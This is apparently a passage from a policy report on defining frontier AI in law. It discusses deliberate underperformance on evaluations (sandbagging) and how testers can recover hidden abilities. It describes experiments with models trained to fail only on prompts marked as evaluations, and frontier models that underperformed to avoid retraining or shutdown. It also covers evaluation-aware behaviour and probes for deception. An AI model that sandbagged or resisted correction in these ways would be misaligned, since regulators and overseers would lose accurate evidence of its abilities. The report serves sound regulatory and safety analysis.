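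Jang and colleagues trained models to exploit this weakness. In one experiment, they taught Qwen3-14B to underperform on biology questions only when the prompt marked them as part of an evaluation. They then rewarded it for correct answers and for using a search tool. The model searched more often. Its accuracy rose on unmarked questions but fell on marked ones.

On a test of writing efficient code for AI chips, a model that was only told to underperform regained its full ability within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while a model trained to underperform kept its ability hidden for more than 500 steps.

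Even the resistant models in the biology and programming tests quickly stopped resisting when the researchers trained them on correct answers. Worked examples show a model what to do, while reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries. Jang and colleagues also found that models had more difficulty resisting training on tasks with partial credit than on multiple-choice questions. If one attempt passes three checks and another passes five, training can favor the better one even though neither is fully correct. This is a reason to grade a hacking test by how far the model gets into a network, as well as by whether it reaches the end.

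All these experiments may make recovering hidden capabilities look easier than it would be in practice. A password-locked model follows a simple rule that researchers added late, usually by fine-tuning. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. A company trying to hide a model's capabilities might also try to stop auditors from fine-tuning it, which Greenblatt and colleagues made no serious effort to do.

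### Adding noise

Testers can also make small random changes to a model's weights, which normally makes the model worse. But if sandbagging is more fragile than the ability it hides, the changes may disrupt the sandbagging first and raise the score. Testers don't need correct examples for training, though they still have to be able to grade the test.

Early experiments with this method were promising, but Taylor and colleagues got weaker results when they tried it on Cedar and Oak after their game. They divided each model's best score under noise by its normal score. On tasks where the models were sandbagging, the average ratio was 1.09, so a score of 40% would rise to about 44%. On tasks where the models performed well, it was 1.04. The difference was statistically significant, but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model reliably. For models that had only been told to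 underperform, the ratio was typically about 2.

Jang and colleagues found a clearer effect. On programming tasks, moderate noise temporarily improved their sandbagging models' performance, while honest performance declined steadily. With more noise, both fell toward zero. The method's success seems to depend heavily on how the developer hid the ability, which an outside tester would not know. The method also requires many repeated runs, which are expensive when each hacking task takes a model hours.

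### Reading a model's internal activity

While a model processes text, it produces many numbers that researchers can record. A probe is a small program trained to recognize a pattern in those numbers, such as the difference between statements the model treats as true and those it treats as false. If the pattern for falsehood appears when the model gives a wrong answer, the model may be able to give the right one.

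The blue team's probes did better than its other methods in the first phase. They picked up signs of deception in Cedar across many tests. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and they failed on Oak. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their correct warning about Cedar.

Probes have improved since then. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to know was false. In one test, two models both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them had it. Nobody could have told the lie from the honest denial by reading the text. The best probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

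Hollinsworth and colleagues tested for hidden goals and sabotage, not hidden ability. The difference matters for a law about hacking because their probes look for statements the model believes to be false, and a model that gives up on a hacking task or uses a tool badly can do so without saying anything false. Testers could ask the model afterwards whether it had done its best and probe its answer, but Taylor and colleagues list this among the methods they had not tried.

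False alarms also matter more when most developers are honest. Suppose that five of 100 models are sandbagging, and a probe for hidden ability works as well as this one did for hidden goals. It would flag about five sandbagging models and about three of the 95 honest ones, so more than a third of the models it flagged would be honest. The probe would be accurate enough to help decide which models to examine more closely, but not to justify punishing a company.

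Niyigaba and colleagues go further by using internal activity to recover the hidden ability. They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, in four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 exam questions twice, once when told to answer correctly and once when given incentives to fail. When the models failed on purpose, groups of heads that normally worked together became less closely connected.

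The researchers then switched off the heads whose connections had weakened most. In all four models, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of heads at random. The models' accuracy when honest fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. But to choose the heads, the researchers had to compare the same model when it was honest and when it was sandbagging. A regulator who receives a model that is already sandbagging has no honest version to compare it with.

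There may also be a limit that better probes can't overcome. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves that if the trigger for a hidden behavior is complex enough to resemble a cryptographic code, no probe can learn to recognize it in new cases better than by guessing. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and describes the worst case, so probes may still work against simpler triggers, including those in most experiments so far.

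### What testers need

Most of the better methods require more access than a customer has. The table shows what testers need for each method and its main weakness found in experiments.

| Method | Access to the model | What else testers need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading answers, asking questions | The same as a customer's | An honest model for comparison | Missed Cedar and accused honest models |
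| Adding noise | Weights | Many repeated runs | Honest models sometimes improve too |
| Reading internal activity | Weights, or recordings of the activity | Examples of honest and dishonest statements | Harmless quirks can cause false alarms |
| Training on correct answers | Permission to fine-tune | At least one correct answer, sometimes hundreds | Honest models sometimes improve too |
| Reinforcement learning | Permission to fine-tune | A reliable way to grade attempts | Some models can resist it |

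Anyone can try all these methods on an open-weight model, so a developer that releases one has little chance of keeping an ability hidden for long. For a closed model, the developer has to cooperate. It could give officials a copy of the weights, which creates a risk of theft, or train the model on its own computers under their instructions. In the second case, officials need a way to confirm that the developer trained and tested the right model.

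Correct answers are the hardest thing to get, especially for abilities beyond the testers' own. A hacking contest comes with published solutions, but if officials want to know whether a model can find a kind of software flaw that no human expert has found, they have no solution to show it. A correct worked example for biological weapons might be as dangerous as the model, so an expert who could write one might have good reason not to.

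Training a locked model on a weaker model's answers may help recover its hidden ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their hidden ability. Jang and colleagues recovered a locked model's full programming ability by training it only on high-quality answers from a model less than a third its size.

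That approach still requires the weaker model to produce some good answers and testers to recognize them. A computer can often check whether a hacking attack works, but a plan for making a pathogen is much harder to check safely. A benchmark threshold for hacking is therefore easier to defend against concealment than one for biological weapons.

### Models that notice they are being tested

A model might also sandbag without its developer's knowledge. Jang and colleagues tested whether frontier models would underperform if they learned that high scores could lead to retraining or shutdown. When the prompt explained the training process and gave a strategy for failing, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. When the prompt said only that a model was in training, the model rarely tried to avoid its effects.

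Some models gave wrong answers for another reason, apparently withholding the correct answer to a dangerous biology question to prevent harm. A developer could therefore get a misleadingly low score by training its model to be cautious, so officials can't assume that a company is dishonest because its model underperforms.

Underperformance also depends on the type of test. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) made models more aware that they were being tested, which increased underperformance. But on programming tasks, models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they would fail and then produced correct code. Code may be harder to sabotage than a multiple-choice answer, which would be a reason to prefer hacking tests that require a working attack. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably could not sandbag undetectably without specific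 training, but they say they can't give strong assurances.

### Defining ability by a budget

If testers can recover an ability more easily than they can prove that someone hid it, the law could drop intent as a test. It could cover any model that reaches the threshold score after a stated amount of elicitation, measured in money, staff time, computation and correct examples. Executive Order 14110 similarly covered models that people could "easily" modify, but it did not specify an amount of effort.

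Under this definition, a model that was not trained to score low but gains 10 points from one example is no longer a false alarm. Someone misusing the model could get the same gain in the same way, so the higher score measures the danger better. The law would also treat hidden abilities, refusals and failed attempts to remove abilities alike. The invented models below show the effect with a threshold of 50%.

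| Model | Score as released | After $10,000 of elicitation | After $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to hide its ability | 20% | 60% | 65% |
| Refuses hacking tasks | 0% | 61% | 66% |
| Bad at hacking | 20% | 24% | 52% |

A test of the released models would exempt all three. A test with a budget of $10,000 would cover the two that already have the ability, and a budget of $1 million would also cover the weak one, because that is enough to teach it the ability. Legislators could base the budget on what a realistic attacker could do. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so testing one might require a larger budget than testing a closed model that customers can only send prompts to.

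If testers trained the earlier dense model with 400 billion parameters on 2,560 examples of 2,000 tokens each, one pass would take about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the formula for training compute. That computation would cost less than $10 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Reinforcement learning with 500 rounds of 1,000 attempts, each 50,000 tokens long, would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP and cost roughly $56,000. The actual cost of reinforcement learning would probably be higher, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it.

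Skilled staff would cost much more. The blue team spent an average of 48 hours on each model and still got most of them wrong. Six specialists working for three months would put in about 3,000 hours, which would cost $450,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 77 models would exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2026. Testing all of them this thoroughly would take about 231,000 hours, more than three times what the 36 people in the Commission's evaluation unit could work in a year.

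A regulator could save most of this effort by starting with a basic test and doing full elicitation only where it might change the result. A model that scores above the threshold as released needs no elicitation, because the law already covers it. A small model far below the threshold might need only a few correct examples. The regulator would focus on models that score low despite a large amount of training compute, or that do much worse on dangerous tasks than on similar harmless ones.

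The law would also have to specify who tests the model, because two teams with the same budget could get different scores. Developers know their own models best but may want a low score, while independent testers may need weeks to learn what the developer's engineers already know. A workable rule could have both test the model and count the higher score.

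## Whether the law can update its thresholds and deter concealment

An outdated threshold does less damage if officials can change it quickly, and a developer is less likely to hide an ability if the consequences of getting caught would outweigh the benefits. Both depend as much on the rest of the law as on the test used to define frontier AI.

### A threshold that rose almost a thousandfold

The United States has tried to regulate a fast-moving technology with a fixed number before. In the 1990s, exporters needed a license to sell powerful computers abroad, because a buyer could use them for work such as designing nuclear weapons. Officials rated each machine in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how the limit changed. The first two figures below applied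 to exports in general, and the rest to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

| Change | License needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose about 970-fold in ten years, close to doubling every year. If it had stayed at its 1996 level, the rule would have covered many ordinary office computers by 2004, when new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

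Raising the MTOPS limit did not fix the measure's flaws. In *Export Controls* (2000), the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that people could link cheap computers not subject to export controls into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. The GAO called MTOPS outdated and invalid. It recommended removing the measure, and two other expert reports soon did the same. A study commissioned by the government had reached a similar conclusion in 1995.

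The replacement took until 2006. A 1997 law required the president to justify each new limit to Congress and delayed some changes by six months. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls, but kept them because the statute required it. The House narrowly rejected a repeal in 2003. Officials adopted a new formula, which measures performance in weighted teraflops, after an international agreement in December 2005, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains.

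Presidents could therefore change the number several times in a few years, while changing the unit took more than a decade from the first official warning. An AI law that lets an agency adjust the 10^26 threshold but not replace training compute with another measure could have the same problem. So could a law that lets an agency raise the required score on a named benchmark but not change the benchmark.

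The export limits also became less tied to the danger they were meant to control, because presidents raised them mainly when foreign buyers could already get computers that fast. The GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not adequately assessed what a foreign military could do with machines below the new limit. Since 2002 the government had attached extensive conditions to the export of 29 computers. Under the new limit, 28 of them could go to countries such as China without a license. The Defense Department replied that listing every military use was impractical.

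A relative definition of frontier AI can drift away from the danger in the same way.

### What slows an American agency

Federal agencies can usually update a regulation faster than Congress can amend a law, but the process is still slow. *Legal Considerations* describes the usual steps. The agency publishes a proposed change, invites public comments, responds to them and publishes a final rule, which takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. Getting from proposal to final rule takes several months to several years. For economically significant rules, a White House office called OIRA also reviews the costs and benefits, which typically adds several months.

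Suppose updating a compute threshold takes 18 months and training efficiency triples each year. By the time the new threshold takes effect, developers would need only about a fifth as much compute to reach the same ability. The agency would therefore have to set the threshold by forecasting how efficient training will be by then.

Agencies can skip some rulemaking steps for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023 when it waived the normal 30-day wait for new limits on AI chip sales to China. The previous limits were a year old, and Nvidia had responded to them by selling China the A800, a version of its A100 chip whose slower connections kept it just within the rules. Nvidia did this openly and legally, but the episode shows how quickly an industry can design a product around a published number.

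Courts can also overturn an agency's definition. Judges once had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, under a doctrine called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now follow an agency's reading only if they find it persuasive.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that the term included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court found the law ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court could decide for itself which reading was better.

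An AI agency could face the same kind of lawsuit. A federal law might cover any model that performs as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and in 2028 the agency might announce that 10^25 FLOP is now enough to reach that level. If the law never gave the agency power to set this figure, a developer could challenge the figure in court on that ground.

Congress can prevent most of these problems with explicit wording. A statute could:

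- direct a named agency to define "frontier model" and update the definition regularly
- let the agency change the kind of test as well as the number
- set a deadline for each update, and shorten or remove the comment period and White House review
- provide a temporary definition that applies until the agency acts, as Executive Order 14110 did with 10^26 operations.

The law should also state the definition's purpose. Congress currently only has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for failing that test just twice, both times in 1935. Some justices want a stricter rule, under which Congress would make the main policy decisions and agencies would fill in details. The separate "major questions" doctrine makes judges suspicious when an agency claims sweeping economic power from vague wording. A statute that tells the agency to cover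 models able to help a novice build a biological weapon is safer from legal challenge than one that tells it to cover whatever it considers advanced.

Updating thresholds quickly has drawbacks too. Public comments can reveal mistakes that a faster process might miss, and a very broad power to change the thresholds would let unelected officials decide which companies to regulate. Public comment is awkward for a secret benchmark because the agency can't publish the questions, but it could still take comments on the skills the test measures and the score that triggers coverage.

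American courts have long been wary of letting private organizations set legal duties. This would be another problem for a law tied to a private index such as Epoch AI's, which is recalculated whenever new results arrive. To address this, Congress could have an agency adopt a particular version of the index each year. A declining compute threshold written into the statute would need no rulemaking.

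### Brussels can amend, Sacramento can only recommend

The European Commission has much more freedom. Under the official text of *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk, it "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

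The Commission can also add to the benchmarks and indicators used to classify models, so it could give benchmark scores a larger role without new legislation. No American agency has that power over a statutory definition of frontier AI.

The Commission has not yet used this power to change the compute threshold. The Act's text as of July 27, 2026, which includes that year's amendments, still sets it at 10^25 FLOP, and it appears not to have changed since. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and put the criteria for systemic risk, presumably including benchmark results, on a list of lower priorities. In April Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

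Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 included a similar power, letting the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. To address opponents' concerns, legislators replaced this with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to a September 2025 analysis by a California Assembly committee. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the Legislature can adopt the recommendations.

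The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology's page on the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, invited comments until June 1, 2026. If the Legislature passed a new definition in 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028. At threefold algorithmic progress a year, reaching a given ability would then take about a third of the compute it takes now.

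A law firm and a think tank disagree about what the review is supposed to correct. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents it as protection against "scope creep" as more models cross the 10^26 threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees it as a way to avoid missing capable models that need less compute. It points out that the law would not cover DeepSeek's then-latest models, although government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones.

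The statute's wording favors Orrick's reading. It requires the department to make "frontier model" apply to models at the frontier of AI development, not to models above a certain level of danger. The department must also align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes, so a new or revised federal definition could change California's.

| | European Commission | California Department of Technology | US federal agency |
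|---|---|---|---|
| Can it change the threshold? | Yes | No, it advises the Legislature | Only if a statute allows it |
| Can it add a benchmark test? | Yes | It can recommend one | Depends on the statute |
| Likely delay after a proposal | At least three months for objections | About a year | Several months to several years |
| Result by early December 2026 | Threshold unchanged | First report due by January 1 | No federal frontier statute enacted |

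California's legislators introduced several AI bills on December 7, the first day of the new session, without waiting for the first report. The governor's office had announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One of the bills, AB 1, would build on SB 53, according to Mowshowitz, who supports it in *RTFB* (2026). Another, SB 27, would let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services adjust the bill's cap on compute for frontier research, although legislators refused in 2025 to let an official change a definition.

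The Great American AI Act, as drafted, would override state laws on AI model development for three years if Congress passed it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### When a developer would want a low score

Developers normally want high scores because customers compare models on programming, mathematics and reasoning, and investors watch the same results. A company that deliberately lowered its model's score on a general benchmark to avoid reporting to the state would lose far more in sales than it saved.

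The known cases of manipulation are in that direction. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where it came second. The downloadable version ranked far lower. Meta had given a tester a different model from the one it released, although it had not hidden a dangerous ability.

There is no publicly documented case of an AI developer deliberately lowering a benchmark score to escape a legal duty. This is only weak evidence that developers would not do it, because they have had almost no reason to try. Few legal duties depend on a score, and the only American rule that uses one dates from June 2026 and is voluntary.

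Companies have the strongest motive to hide abilities that customers don't pay for. Few buyers choose a chatbot for its knowledge of nerve agents, so a low score on a chemical weapons test doesn't hurt sales. Security teams, however, will pay for a model that finds flaws in software, and Anthropic publicized Mythos's hacking ability even as it withheld the model. Concealment is therefore most tempting for biological and chemical weapons, where testers also find it hardest to get the correct answers they need to recover a hidden ability.

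A developer that uses a model only internally doesn't need to impress customers with it, and can use the model's full ability for its own research while showing officials a weaker version. If the law applies only on release, the developer doesn't need the weaker version, because it can avoid the law by keeping the model private.

Developers also have more reason to conceal capabilities when being covered by the law is more burdensome. A transparency report costs little, but a delayed release can cost a great deal. Anthropic lost nineteen days of sales under the export controls of June 2026. If developers come to expect similar treatment for any model with a high hacking score, they have more to gain from a low one.

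A company has easier ways to get a low score than training its model to fail. It can give the model a short time limit, few tools and a mediocre prompt, then report the result truthfully. This requires no written plan that investigators could find, and the company can defend each choice as a way to save money. A law against lying doesn't cover this unless it also sets a minimum standard for elicitation.

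### Volkswagen's test-detecting cars

Volkswagen has already built a product that behaved differently when tested. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the drive. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation.

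The official tests missed this for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found it in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, using portable equipment to measure exhaust from three diesel cars as they were driven. The two Volkswagens met the standard in a laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit.

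The researchers published their results in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit the cheating for another 16 months. It blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. It confessed only after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

The fraud affected about 11 million cars worldwide. In the United States, Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, most of it to buy back cars and compensate owners. Two employees went to prison there. By 2020 the fraud had cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

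An AI developer might have a motive like Volkswagen's. Drivers noticed power and fuel economy but not nitrogen oxides, so the company could cheat on something that mattered to regulators but not to buyers. Its software also resembles the experimental models that do badly only when a prompt marks a question as part of an evaluation.

In one respect, the fraud was easier to detect than similar fraud in AI would be, because anyone could buy the car, drive it and measure the exhaust. The nearest equivalent for a model is to compare its official score with what customers do with it. If a model scores 10% on the government's hacking test while security firms use it to find serious flaws every week, officials have a reason to re-examine it. This comparison is impossible for a model that isn't released to the public.

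American law also forbids fitting a car with a device that defeats its emission controls, so regulators don't always have to prove that the company lied. An AI law could similarly forbid training a model to underperform on an official evaluation. It would need exceptions for research on sandbagging and for developers that openly train a model to refuse dangerous requests or try to remove a dangerous ability.

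### Penalties large enough to matter

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The EU's fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover also apply to misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information.

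A simple calculation shows the difference. A penalty deters a purely self-interested company only if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from concealment

Suppose a company could avoid a delay costing $50 million by hiding an ability. A single $1 million penalty in California would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. If its turnover were $10 billion, the EU could fine it $300 million, which would deter it if the chance of being caught were more than one in six. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and action under other laws, which made up most of Volkswagen's costs and would probably also matter more than the fine in California.

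If a score-based law's honesty rule covers only developers of frontier models, a developer that cheats to keep its model's score below the frontier threshold could escape that rule along with the law's other requirements. Legislators can avoid this by applying the rule to every developer that submits a score, or to every developer above a modest level of compute or spending.

### Employees, auditors and resident assessors

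Penalties for concealment work only if somebody discovers it. Employees are the most likely to know about deliberate concealment, because training a model to fail takes data, computing time and tests to confirm that it worked. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report safety risks, requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and entitles successful whistleblowers to their legal fees. Its protections focus on staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who came across the training data might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

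A whistleblower can reveal a plan, but not an ability that nobody knows about. If training meant to remove hacking skill has only hidden it, every employee may believe the low score is accurate. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but they can report it only after someone has noticed the deception.

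Auditors can look for inconsistencies without a tip from an employee. They can compare the published score with internal results, ask why a model trained with a lot of compute scored poorly, and check whether the tested version is the one the company uses. But an audit of whether a company followed its own safety framework may involve only documents and interviews. To look for a hidden ability, auditors would also need the right to fine-tune the model.

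An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the requirement was dropped before the bill passed. Illinois will therefore be the first state to require them, from 2028. In Brussels, signatories of an open letter complained in November 2026 that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. California's SB 27 would require independent verification of monthly reports on how large developers divide their compute. Such reports might expose an unexplained training run, but they would not show what a model can do.

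*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as relying on companies to disclose evidence about risks and on government bodies to check their claims. It says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

Outside assessors have gained closer access through private agreements. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information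 and ask for delays.

Assessors inside a company could notice things that no outside tester would see, such as a model that did well on an internal hacking test in March and badly on the official one in June. They could question the engineers and, where their access allows, compare earlier versions of the model. They might also see models the company never plans to release.

But their access depends on the company's consent, and a company planning to deceive a regulator could narrow their work or end the agreement. Six people also can't follow every training run at a large developer. A legislature could make the arrangement harder to escape by requiring it for the largest developers, giving assessors the right to fine-tune any model, and letting them report a suspected hidden ability directly to the regulator, without the company's redactions.
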